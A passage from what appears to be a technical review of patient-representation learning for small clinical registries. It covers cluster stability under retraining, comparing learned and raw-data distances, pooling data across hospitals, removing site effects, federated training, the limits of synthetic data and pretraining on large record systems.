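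It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The first three results below are average agreement with the published grouping. The last is average agreement with a grouping that the same method produced from shuffled data:

| What Salman and colleagues repeated | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Clustering only, on random 80% subsamples | 0.954 |
| Autoencoder and clustering, on random 80% subsamples | 0.406 |
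| Autoencoder and clustering, on the same patients with new seeds | 0.400 |
| Autoencoder and clustering, on subsamples of shuffled data | 0.199 |

The first test keeps the latent space fixed, so it measures only whether k-means draws the same boundaries in that space. On this test alone, the groups would look almost perfectly reproducible. The test also could not identify the right number of groups. In similar runs used to choose that number, six groups scored 0.955, but every number from four to eight scored at least 0.889.

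Retraining the autoencoder changed the groups considerably. Of the pairs of patients placed together in at least one of the two groupings, about 93% were together in both when only the clustering was redone, but only 34% were when the autoencoder was retrained. Changing only the random seeds lowered the index to 0.400, so most of the instability came from training rather than from which patients were in the subsample. In a registry with a twenty-third as many patients, sampling would probably add much more instability than it did here.

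The shuffled data show how much agreement the method produces without any real structure. Salman and colleagues shuffled each column separately, which keeps every variable's distribution but breaks the links between variables. The index was still 0.199, possibly because a common yes-or-no variable can split patients the same way each time even if it is unrelated to the others. Roughly half of the 0.406 is therefore not evidence of distinct types of patient.

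Some groups were more stable than others. The group with anaemia and low albumin (a blood protein) had an average overlap of 0.614 with its closest match after retraining, on a scale from 0 to 1. The warfarin and kidney groups had overlaps of 0.435 and 0.446, compared with an average of 0.378 for shuffled data.

The difference in mortality between groups was more robust. In the published grouping, the share of patients who died ranged from 11.1% to 48.1% across the six groups, a gap of 37.0 percentage points. The gap was at least 18.8 points in all 100 retrainings on subsamples and never exceeded 4.4 points in the shuffled data. But the groups kept the same order when ranked by mortality in only 16% of retrainings, and the group with the highest mortality matched the original one in 36%.

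We would expect this pattern if severity varied continuously, because cutting a continuous scale into six pieces produces a mortality gradient wherever the cuts fall. Salman and colleagues also conclude that the groups are overlapping parts of a continuum. They caution that the death rates cannot be compared as risks, because median follow-up ranged from 5.3 days in one group to 854.9 days in another.

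The groups also failed a check over time. Salman and colleagues trained the model on patients from 2014 to 2016 and applied it to patients from later years. They decided in advance that no group's share of patients should change by more than five percentage points, but the largest change was 9.0 points. Mortality in the matched groups differed by up to 8.8 points.

Changes in treatment probably contributed. In the published grouping, the warfarin group shrank from 19.6% of patients in the earliest period to 10.9% in the latest, as newer drugs replaced warfarin. Later patients also had shorter records, with an average of 1.59 hospital stays instead of 3.47, so a variable such as "ever prescribed warfarin" had less time to become positive. The effect of shorter records is hard to separate from the real change in treatment.

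Agreement with the published groups was 0.432 after retraining on the original variables, but fell to 0.148 after similar retraining on variables recalculated from a single admission. Most of the drop came from losing seven variables unavailable for single admissions.

Salman and colleagues note that any clinical version would need a fixed encoder and fixed group centres, so that the same record is always assigned to the same group. The choice of trained encoder would still be partly arbitrary.

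Instability also depends on the type of model. Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, trained 4,200 models on real and shuffled data. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, was highly stable. Variational autoencoders were largely stable, and denoising autoencoders, which learn to repair deliberately corrupted records, were unstable. The pattern was similar in a dataset of only about 700 samples. However, they measured stability after allowing linear adjustments between models, including stretching, which can change which samples are nearest to each other. Their more favourable result for variational autoencoders therefore does not contradict ATLAS-AF.

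Clustering can be sensitive to the seed even without an autoencoder. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write clinical notes, ran the same clustering with three seeds and got 17, 20 and 21 groups, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.727.

### Comparing with distances on the raw data

A stable set of neighbours is useful only if it beats a simpler search. In *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records*, Li, Shukla and colleagues (2025) compared five non-variational autoencoders on 13,752 patients from a Kansas hospital and 9,568 from one in Wisconsin. They predicted acute kidney injury and death within a year of discharge for each test patient by taking the majority outcome among the 5 to 20 nearest training patients.

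They measured success mainly with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases that the search predicts. It is 1 when both shares are 100%. With Euclidean distance, the denoising autoencoder did best across 168 combinations of settings, although Way and colleagues had found this type of model the least stable. So a model can be good at finding patients with the same outcome even if it doesn't find the same patients each time.

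Li and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distances, but they learned the matrix from patients' outcomes instead of using the covariance. The learned distance gives more weight to differences that separate patients with and without the outcome. Some of their results for Kansas, with five neighbours, were:

| Search on | F1, Euclidean distance | F1, best learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.284 | 0.381 |
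| Plain autoencoder | 0.330 | 0.345 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.364 | 0.385 |
| Robust autoencoder | 0.344 | 0.412 |

Every autoencoder improved on the raw data with Euclidean distance, but most of that advantage disappeared with a learned distance. The best autoencoder's remaining lead of 0.031 was about as large as the variation between test folds. In the Wisconsin data, autoencoders rarely beat the raw data once both used learned distances.

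Learning a distance requires many outcomes. A full matrix for the example registry's 40 variables has 820 separate numbers, far too many to estimate from 60 relapses. A matrix for three latent dimensions has only six. Kim and Dubin instead learn one weight per variable, using a regression that drops variables unrelated to the outcome. In their simulations and intensive-care data, prediction models built on patients selected with these weights ranked patients by risk much better but were slightly less well calibrated.

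A distance learned from one outcome measures how similar patients are with respect to that outcome. Two patients at high risk of kidney injury, one from an infection and the other from a drug, may therefore be close neighbours even though they need different care.

Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*, propose a check that needs no outcomes. For compressed representations, their score combines four measures:

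- *Neighbour preservation* is the share of a patient's nearest neighbours in the raw data who remain nearest neighbours in the latent space. If six of ten remain, it is 0.6.
- *Trustworthiness* falls when the latent space brings in false neighbours, especially ones who were far away in the raw data.
- *Shepard correlation* measures whether pairs of patients keep the same order when ranked by distance.
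- *Distance error* is the average squared difference between the raw and latent distances.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues tested 11 methods on four sets of blood counts, with 30,000, 500, 377 and 364 records. Variational autoencoders consistently did poorly, which they attribute to a conflict between the penalty on the latent space and preserving distances accurately. No method was best on all four datasets. TransTab, a transformer for tables, scored over 125% higher than PCA on the 500 Iraqi records, but PCA scored 39.7% higher than TransTab on the largest dataset.

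The rankings on the small datasets are uncertain because every run used fixed random seeds. The score also weights its four measures differently for each dataset. An algorithm chooses the weights that maximise the average score, with a penalty for relying too heavily on one measure, so the weights favour measures on which the representations do well. Reporting the four measures separately avoids this problem.

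A high score means the latent space reproduces the distances between patients in the raw data, but those distances may not be clinically relevant. If the raw data separate patients by hospital because hospital A recorded fatigue differently, a latent space with a high score will separate them too. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues leave the link between their score and clinical tasks to future work.

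### Asking clinicians

In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026) compared computed similarities with clinicians' judgements. They turned the notes of 4,267 Czech breast-cancer patients into numbers without training a generative patient model, but their evaluation would work for any kind of representation. They paired each of ten typical patients with five others, and three clinicians rated the 50 pairs from 0 to 10 on ten kinds of similarity, such as tumour type, treatment and family history.

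The best of 42 versions of the method had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.31 with the clinicians. If there were no ties, that version would agree with the clinicians on the order in about two of every three comparisons. The figure is probably optimistic, because Zelina and colleagues chose the best version using the same 50 pairs they tested it on.

Scores for individual categories varied widely around the average. One of the best versions reached 0.62 for type of treatment and for family history, but only 0.05 for social history and 0.15 for medication. Zelina and colleagues judged the results for six of the ten categories to be mostly random. Age was one of the six, because the text of the notes did not include it.

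The clinicians agreed poorly with each other on social history, allergies and side effects, so a low correlation in those categories may be due to vague questions as much as to a bad method. Zelina and colleagues also chose the comparison patients with an early version of their system to make sure that some were similar. This is reasonable with so few ratings, but it may have favoured methods that resemble the early version.

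### A test for the example registry

To test a similar-patient search, the builder can combine these checks:

1. Write down what the search is for, such as choosing a second treatment, and fix the distance measure and the number of neighbours in advance.
2. Retrain the whole model on 50 random subsets of 480 patients, including any scaling and filling-in of missing values. Then retrain it 50 times on one of those subsets, changing only the seed.
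3. Use each trained encoder to represent all 600 patients, and list every patient's ten nearest neighbours. For each pair of refits, count how many neighbours the two lists share. Chance alone would give about 0.17 out of ten. Report the average for all patients and for each important group.
4. Shuffle each column and repeat the procedure. Then repeat it again, shuffling only within each hospital. The second version keeps differences between the hospitals, so it shows how much of the stability could come from source effects.
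5. Run the same search on the raw variables, after putting them on a common scale. Compare how well the two searches predict relapse, and how many neighbours they share.
6. Ask at least three clinicians to rate neighbours from both searches, mixed with randomly chosen patients and without labels. Ask about the purpose in step 1, not about similarity in general, and check how well the clinicians agree with one another.

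Stable neighbours alone are weak evidence of real structure. A search on the raw variables gives the same neighbours every time, even in shuffled data, because it involves no training. An autoencoder that reproduces its input very accurately would do nearly the same. A high overlap in step 4 therefore means that the overlap can't be used as evidence of real structure, though it doesn't show that the model is bad. The decision then depends on steps 5 and 6.

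Suppose two refits on different subsets share on average 4.5 of a patient's ten nearest neighbours, refits with new seeds share 5.0, and refits on shuffled data share 2.0. More than half of each list would change with retraining, mostly because of the seed. The builder can make the lists more stable by combining refits, for example by showing only patients who are among the ten nearest in at least half of them. That may leave only three or four patients, but the selection will depend much less on chance in training.

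If the overlap for rare-subtype patients is only 2.2, combining refits may leave no names. The search should then report that it found no reliable match.

Each clinician would rate nine candidates for each of 20 query patients (three from each search and three random ones), making 180 judgements. Including five query patients with the rare subtype would at least expose gross failures in that group. With 20 query patients, the study can reliably detect a difference between the two searches only if the average difference is at least about two-thirds of its standard deviation across query patients. If the clinicians rate both searches about equally and the raw-data search predicts relapse just as well, the raw-data search is the better choice, because retraining the model cannot change that search's results and clinicians can see which variables made two patients similar.

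## Training on patients from different hospitals and populations

When a model is trained on patients from several hospitals, two patients can be close together in latent space because the same hospital recorded both. The builder has to decide which differences between hospitals the model should learn, and how much data from one hospital can contribute to a model of patients at another.

### Which differences should count

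Hospitals A and B in the example registry could differ in four ways:

- *Illness.* The disease may take a different form, for example because a genetic variant is more common near hospital B. The representation should capture this.
- *Case mix.* Hospital B may see more severe cases of the same disease. The representation should reflect each patient's severity, whichever hospital they attend.
- *Treatment.* Hospital B may use a newer drug. A forecast needs to take this into account, but as a recorded treatment and not as part of the patient's illness.
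- *Recording.* Hospital A records fatigue less completely than hospital B. This should not affect the representation.

Hospitals that convert their records to a common format still differ in their patients, their treatments, how often they measure things and how fully they document care (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*).

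The builder often cannot tell from the records alone which kind of difference is present. If creatinine is higher at hospital B, its patients may have worse kidneys or its laboratory may read high. Measuring the same people in both places would settle this, so the builder of the registry could send blood samples from 30 patients to both laboratories. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) describes earlier research that scanned the same people's brains at several centres. Differences between scanners and between the people each centre recruited were both about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

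### How group size affects training

Training minimises the average loss over all patients. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, write this average as a sum over groups:

L = (1/N) Σ n_g · L_g

Here n_g is the number of patients in group g, L_g is their average loss and N is the total number of patients. The 30 rare-subtype patients have a weight of 30/600 = 0.05. A change to the model that raises their average loss by 1 still lowers the overall loss if it lowers the average loss of the other 570 by more than about 0.053.

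A model can therefore have a good average loss and still do badly on a small group. Chen and colleagues note that a group's excess loss, meaning its loss above the best possible value for that group, can be as much as N/n_g times the average excess. If the average excess is 0.01, the excess for the five rare-subtype patients at hospital B could be as high as 1.2.

Giving small groups more weight corrects this, but heavy weights make the model more likely to memorise individual patients. If the registry's four combinations of hospital and subtype were weighted equally, those five patients would each count 30 times as much as in the plain average.

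The loss can also favour using a latent dimension to store the hospital. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that the best linear variational autoencoder recovers the data's principal components, which are the directions in which patients vary most. Suppose ten of the registry's variables are one standard deviation higher at hospital B, and otherwise vary independently with a variance of 1. Along the direction that separates the hospitals, the variance is

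1 + 10 · (1/6) · (5/6) ≈ 2.4

Suppose also that severity affects eight other variables, giving each pair a correlation of 0.15. The variance along the severity direction is 1 + 7 · 0.15 ≈ 2.1. A linear model with one latent dimension would use that dimension for the hospital and ignore severity. Nonlinear models need not behave exactly this way, but they also reduce the loss by storing whatever explains many variables at once.

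### When pooling beats separate training

Estimating a single mean illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of pooling data. Suppose the model builder wants to estimate average creatinine at hospital B. The true means at the two hospitals differ by δ, and the variance among patients is σ² at both.

Using only hospital B's 100 patients gives an unbiased estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/100. Pooling all 600 reduces the random error to σ²/600, but five-sixths of the patients come from hospital A, so the estimate is off by 5δ/6 on average. Pooling is better if

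σ²/600 + (25/36)δ² < σ²/100

Subtracting σ²/600 from both sides leaves (25/36)δ² < σ²/120, so δ² must be below 0.012σ², and δ below about 0.11σ. With n_A and n_B patients, the general condition is

δ² < σ² · (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the observed difference between the two hospitals. Pooling therefore helps only when the true difference is smaller than this standard error, so the data can't reliably show that the difference is small enough for pooling to help. The threshold is higher for smaller groups. For the rare subtype, with 25 patients at hospital A and five at hospital B, it is about 0.49σ.

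The threshold is the same for estimating hospital A's mean, but pooling can do less harm to that estimate. If the hospitals differ by 0.3σ, pooling makes the expected squared error about six times as large for hospital B but only about twice as large for hospital A.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise that gives hospital B's own mean a weight w and hospital A's mean a weight 1 − w. The best weight is

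w = (δ² + σ²/500) / (δ² + σ²/500 + σ²/100)

The more the hospitals differ, the more the estimate relies on hospital B's own patients. The errors below are in units of σ²:

| True difference | Separate | Pooled | Partial pooling | Weight on B's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| 0.11σ | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0059 | 0.59 |
| 0.2σ | 0.0100 | 0.0294 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
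| 0.5σ | 0.0100 | 0.1753 | 0.0096 | 0.96 |

The partial-pooling figures assume that the builder knows δ. Having to estimate δ makes the results worse, sometimes worse than estimating each hospital separately. Two hospitals provide only one noisy difference per variable, so it is safer to estimate a typical difference from all 40 variables, or from many hospitals if the registry has them.

Neural networks can use the same idea. Each hospital gets its own model with parameters θ_h, and training minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from the shared parameters θ:

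L_h(θ_h) + (λ/2) · ‖θ_h − θ‖²

Setting λ to zero gives separate models, and a very large λ gives one pooled model. The builder can choose λ by testing on held-out patients from each hospital.

Chen and colleagues proved that either full pooling or separate training is always within a constant factor of the best method. Their proof assumes hospitals of similar size and a type of loss that neural networks generally do not have. The constant factor can also matter in practice. At a difference of 0.11σ, partial pooling with a known δ has about 42% less error than either full pooling or separate training.

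### What happens when real hospitals pool data

Pooling data across hospitals improves predictions only slightly when each hospital already has plenty of patients. Burkhart and colleagues trained event-sequence transformers on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems and used the representations to predict 12 outcomes. The average AUC was 0.810 with separate models and 0.816 with one model trained on all three systems. When they reduced the local data, a model trained at the other two systems usually did better than a local one if the local hospital had fewer than about 3,000 training patients. Hospital B in the registry has far fewer than that, but hospital A can add only 500 patients, not the tens of thousands available in the study.

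Whether pooling helps can depend on how the builder combines the records. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, compared separate and pooled training on seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Their models predicted outcomes and did not generate records. One used 48 variables matched by hand across the datasets, and pooling lowered its average AUC from 0.780 to 0.774. Another converted every event to English text, and pooling raised its average AUC from 0.776 to 0.788. The first model's AUC fell and the second's rose in all seven datasets. Hur and colleagues think the text kept more of the information that hospitals have in common.

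The choice of hospitals matters too. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training patients from each. Adding a second hospital's data raised the AUC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. To better choose which hospital's data to add, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it told them apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was weak (−0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict performance at the other hospital.

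For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals also reduced accuracy in the worst-served patient group from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small numbers, which is plausible with only 400 test patients, but neither change would have been visible in the average AUC.

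### Giving the model the hospital as an input

Training a separate model for each hospital avoids mixing their data, but a deep model of hospital B would have only 100 patients to learn from. The two latent spaces would also have unrelated coordinates, so a search could not compare patients across hospitals. *Small Data Explainer* (Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, suggesting that a small group may need its own distribution while still borrowing information from others.

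One way to do this is to give both the encoder and the decoder the hospital h as an extra input. The objective for a variational autoencoder becomes

E[log p(x|z,h)] − β · KL(q(z|x,h) ‖ p(z))

Half the patients at each hospital have fatigue. Hospital B records it in all of them, but hospital A records it in only 20% of its patients. For someone with fatigue, the decoder can therefore give a 40% chance of a recorded complaint at hospital A and 100% at hospital B. Since the decoder already receives the hospital as h, storing the hospital in z would add to the penalty without improving reconstruction. To generate patients as hospital B would record them, the builder sets h to B for everyone.

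This can also hide real differences. A single prior p(z) pushes the patients of both hospitals towards the same distribution, even if hospital B's patients are sicker. A separate prior for each hospital, p(z|h), allows the case mix to differ, but the model could then attribute a high creatinine at hospital B to either worse illness or a different laboratory. Letting h affect only the variables that the audit found to be recorded differently, such as fatigue, is safer, because the other variables then keep severity on a common scale. A new hospital has no value of h until someone finds out how it records those variables.

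### Penalties that hide the hospital

Another approach trains a second network to predict the hospital from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) used this *adversarial* penalty and a second penalty that favours representations for which the same prediction rule works at every hospital. On records from four hospital systems, the accuracy of predicting the hospital fell from 72% to 40%, and the AUC at a hospital left out of training rose from 0.819 to 0.842. They do not name the hospitals or give intervals for these figures.

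Zhang and Li assume that a hospital's practices affect its records but not its patients' outcomes. This may hold for differences in how hospitals record fatigue, but it fails if one hospital has a better drug.

If hospitals differ in case mix, a strong enough penalty on representations that help predict the hospital will also remove information about disease severity. Suppose hospital B supplies one-sixth of the patients, and 60% of its patients have severe disease, compared with 20% of hospital A's. A severe patient then has a 37.5% chance of coming from hospital B, and a mild one about 9%, so any representation that accurately records severity will help predict the hospital. Applying the penalty only among patients of similar severity reduces this risk, if both hospitals measure severity in the same way.

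The evidence from other studies is mixed. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that an adversarial penalty made it harder to predict which hospital an X-ray came from but did not reliably improve results at another hospital. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that an adversarial method raised the AUC for predicting readmission across institutions from 0.513 to 0.543, and an invariance penalty raised it to 0.583. Both remained far below the study's best-case reference of 0.693. Rahbar removed site information from brain-scan models after training, which did not harm predictions of a single label but made the models worse at outlining parts of the brain.

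### Controlling the mix of synthetic patients

Sometimes the builder wants to keep group differences in the model but control which patients it generates. Farhadyar, Hackenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Combining propensity score methods with variational autoencoders for generating synthetic data*, do this with *propensity scores*, which here are estimates of the probability that a patient belongs to a particular group. The steps are:

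1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts each real patient's group from the original variables.
2. Place the patients in a two-dimensional latent space, divide it into a grid and average the scores in each cell.
3. Draw positions from the prior and accept or reject each one according to the score of its cell.
4. Decode the accepted positions into synthetic patients.

The method generates patients typical of both groups by accepting only positions with scores near 0.5, and patients typical of one group by favouring cells where that group is common.

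Farhadyar and colleagues tested the method on 2,668 stroke patients from northern and eastern Europe. Blood pressure was similar in both regions and stayed similar in the synthetic data. Northern patients were older, so restricting the output to the kinds of patients found in both regions made the synthetic patients younger than the northern group. This restriction is useful for studying where the two populations overlap, but it excludes many older patients who had strokes.

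The same study deals with *latent subgroups*, which have no labels but may show up as two peaks in a variable's distribution. Before training, the method transforms such a variable to bring the peaks together, and reverses the transformation after decoding. In the stroke data, the time between stroke and trial entry had two peaks, which this method reproduced and other variational autoencoders did not. But the overall improvement was small. The method scored 4.40, compared with 4.85 for a standard variational autoencoder, on a measure of how easily a classifier can tell synthetic patients from real ones, where about 1 means no better than chance.

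### Training without moving the records

Hospitals that cannot share records can use *federated training*. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters, usually weighting each hospital by its number of patients, and sends the result back for another round.

Burkhart and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as pooling the records. After ten rounds, the AUCs were 0.011 to 0.024 lower than those of a comparable pooled model, and most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. Replacing averaging with a more elaborate way of combining the parameters lowered the AUC by 0.13 to 0.17.

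Federated training leaves the differences between hospitals unchanged. Averaging in proportion to patient numbers approximately minimises the same size-weighted loss as training on pooled data, so small groups have just as little influence. The shared model can also memorise patients' data, even though their records never leave the hospital.

### Linking patients measured with different instruments

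Hospitals may use different tests for the same ability, which leaves few or no variables in common. Schächter and colleagues dealt with this by placing the results of their five movement tests for spinal muscular atrophy in one latent space. On average, patients took about two of the tests at each visit, and the method averages the positions from the same visit. It then fits a *mixed-effects model* to each patient's positions over time:

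position = effects shared by all patients + the patient's own deviation + residual error

This is partial pooling between patients, since a patient with few visits stays closer to the general pattern. The decoders reconstruct the test results from the fitted positions. If one test's encoder consistently places patients too high, its positions differ from the fitted ones and the loss rises, so training moves the tests towards a common scale.

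By linking the tests, Schächter and colleagues could analyse 522 patients together. Separate analyses could use only 158 to 318 patients for four of the tests, and the fifth had too few to analyse. They estimated that a year after switching treatment, patients scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on the various tests than they would have without the switch. When they altered the data so that the effect should double, the estimate rose only about 1.6-fold, so they treat the estimates as approximate. Another limitation is that the choice of treatment was not random.

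With three latent dimensions, a standard significance test gave too many false positives because the same data had shaped both the representation and the mixed-effects model. To correct for this, Schächter and colleagues added meaningless random variables, retrained the model 1,000 times and measured how significant those variables appeared by chance.

The method assumes that the tests measure overlapping abilities, and that a few latent dimensions and a simple model of change over time describe those abilities well enough. Some patients must have taken more than one test, at the same visit or at different times, but the tests need not share questions. If hospitals A and B used different symptom questionnaires and nobody had completed both, the model could align them only by assuming that apparently similar patients at the two hospitals were equally ill, which could erase a real difference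 in severity. Asking 50 patients to complete both questionnaires would link them directly.

### Checking the model by hospital and subgroup

The builder should begin by training a simple classifier to predict the hospital from the representations. In the registry, always guessing hospital A is right 83% of the time, so plain accuracy is misleading. Rahbar uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each hospital, and rescales it for K hospitals:

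(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. If the classifier recognises 90% of hospital A's patients and 70% of hospital B's, its balanced accuracy is 80% and its score is 0.6.

The score shows the effect of training only when compared with baselines. Rahbar could predict the site from trained brain-scan models with a score of about 0.9, but untrained copies did just as well and tiny versions of the raw images scored 0.95, so the site information was already in the scans. For the registry, the builder should run the same classifier on the raw variables, on an untrained encoder's output, and on age, severity and subtype alone. If those three variables score 0.2 and the representation scores 0.6, case mix explains only part of the difference. The builder also needs to repeat the test on many random splits.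 In Rahbar's study, trained models appeared to do better in five of 30 comparisons of clinical and demographic predictions on a single split, but in only one with 50 splits, and its intervals overlapped.

A model can contain information about the hospital without letting it dominate the distances between patients. An early measure, from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), divides the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis by the number from the same hospital. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) instead compare two distances for each sample. Adapted to patients, d₁ is the average distance to the five nearest people with the same subtype at the other hospital, and d₂ is the average distance to the five nearest with a different subtype at the same hospital. A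 suitable margin is

(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The margin is positive when patients with the same subtype are closer. If d₁ is 0.6 and d₂ is 0.9, the margin is 0.2. On one set of tissue images, Grisi and colleagues found median margins from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 models. Even the model with the fewest negative margins had them for about 9% of samples, so the builder should look at the whole distribution as well as the median.

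Unequal group sizes distort this margin in the registry. For a rare-subtype patient at hospital A, d₁ uses all five such patients at hospital B, while d₂ uses the closest five out of 475, so d₁ will tend to be larger even if the hospital has no effect. Shuffling the hospital labels within each subtype and recalculating the margins gives a fair baseline.

Evaluations of synthetic patients need the same breakdown, because overall agreement can hide errors in particular groups. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026) found that every generator it tested estimated risk less accurately within subgroups than overall, including one that did well on the whole population. That study used one dataset with a known structure. On intensive-care records, *MedEqualizer* (2025) found that three adversarial generators distorted different groups. One produced too few surviving white patients, especially older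 women, while another produced nearly the right number.

Each group's result also needs a confidence interval. Suppose hospital A has 47 relapses, hospital B has 13, and the AUC is 0.75 at both. The 95% interval is then about ±0.08 for A and ±0.16 for B. A gap of 0.15 could therefore be chance, and finding no gap would not show that the model works equally well at both hospitals.

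## Making up for missing patients with outside data or assumptions

Even with both hospitals pooled, the example registry has only 30 patients with the rare subtype. A trained model could generate 3,000 more, but these synthetic patients would add no information about the subtype beyond what is already in the training records and the model's assumptions. Making up for the missing patients therefore requires either data about other people or a new assumption that is close to true.

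### The limit on synthetic data

The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let X stand for the true characteristics of the population, D for the training records and Z for anything computed from D, such as a trained model or its synthetic patients. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Drawing random numbers does not get around the limit, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, because they are unrelated to the population. The limit rises only if the procedure also uses something from outside that is related to the population, such as another hospital's records or a clinician who rejects impossible patients.

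The rare subtype's response rate in the registry, 12 of 30 or 40%, has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. Suppose a model learns that rate exactly, and an analyst estimates it again from m synthetic patients. The variance of the result is about

0.24/30 + 0.24/m

The standard error is 12.6 points with 30 synthetic patients and 9.0 points with 3,000, and it cannot fall below the original 8.9. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the same limit. Generating more synthetic samples removes the error from drawing a finite number of them, but not the generator's own bias or the uncertainty that comes from its finite training set.

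Real outside data can reduce the uncertainty left by a small sample. If a published trial reported that 45 of 100 patients with the subtype responded, adding them to the registry's 12 of 30 gives 57 of 130, or 44%, and narrows the 95% interval from about ±17.5 points to ±8.5. A builder who doubts that the trial's patients resemble the registry's can count each of them as half a patient, which gives 43%, ±11 points.

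Trials often publish only survival curves and subgroup tables. *SynthIPD* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) converts these into synthetic patient-level data and pools 4,061 reconstructed patients from six trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. These synthetic patients carry outside information because the curves came from real people. But different groups of patients can produce the same curve, and trials usually report subgroups one factor at a time, so the method cannot recover, for example, how age and subtype combine.

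A remedy that adds no information can still improve a model, because models rarely extract everything their training records contain.

### Pretraining on a large record system

Pretraining uses data from patients outside the small cohort. A developer takes a network already trained on a large record system and adapts it to the cohort, either by fitting a simple regression on the network's representations or by continuing to train the whole network (*fine-tuning*).

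*Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) pretrained a network on data from 28.5 million patients to help models that have small training sets. *Advancing Pancreatic Cancer Prediction with a Next Visit Token Prediction Head* later fine-tuned Med-BERT on samples of 10 to 10,000, and it beat the baseline models at every sample size.

More recent work tests whether the benefit survives a change of country. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, pretrained on 3.98 million Taiwanese patients and adapted the results to American records, with a separate network for each outcome. During pretraining, the loss for two patients i and p who will both develop the disease is

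−log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(hᵢ·hₐ/τ) ]

Here h is a patient's representation, scaled to length 1, τ is a constant (0.07), and the sum runs over all the other patients in the training batch. The loss falls as the representations of future cases move closer to each other than to those of everyone else. People who stay free of the disease appear only in the sum, so the loss doesn't pull their representations together, which is reasonable because they may have little in common.

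Zhang measured success mainly with the *area under the precision–recall curve* (AUPRC). This is the average precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) across all levels of recall (the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged). A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, so low values are normal for rare diseases.

On the hospital database MIMIC-IV, pretraining on Taiwanese patients raised the AUPRC for death within 90 days from 0.503 to 0.569. Pretraining on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.593, so the foreign records provided about three-quarters of the benefit. On EHRSHOT, a benchmark of Stanford patients, Zhang compared the pretrained networks with the best published result for each outcome, using either all the labelled patients or only 16 with the outcome and 16 without:

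| Outcome | Best published, 16 + 16 | Pretrained in Taiwan, 16 + 16 | Best published, all | Pretrained in Taiwan, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Hypertension | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| Lupus | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.093 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.472 | 0.305 |
| Intensive-care admission | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.324 | 0.138 |

The Taiwanese records helped with all five diseases tested when labels were scarce, but they made results worse for lupus and pancreatic cancer once labels were plentiful. They never helped with intensive-care admission. Zhang's explanation is that disease risks are similar across populations, while admission depends on local practice and how many beds a hospital has.

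The comparison favours the pretrained networks because they had already learned from Taiwanese patients labelled with the same outcome. The registry could use this method for relapse only if some larger system also records relapse. The number of outside patients may matter less than expected. With 16 + 16 patients, the AUPRC for heart attack was 0.112 without pretraining, 0.144 after pretraining on about 400,000 patients and 0.153 after pretraining on all 3.98 million.

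### Language models as a source of medical knowledge

A large language model can add medical knowledge learned from text, without any outside patient records. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) replaced medical codes with their descriptions and used a language model to turn the text into representations. Forecasts based on these representations were about as good across EHRSHOT's 15 tasks as those of CLMBR-T, a transformer pretrained on health records.

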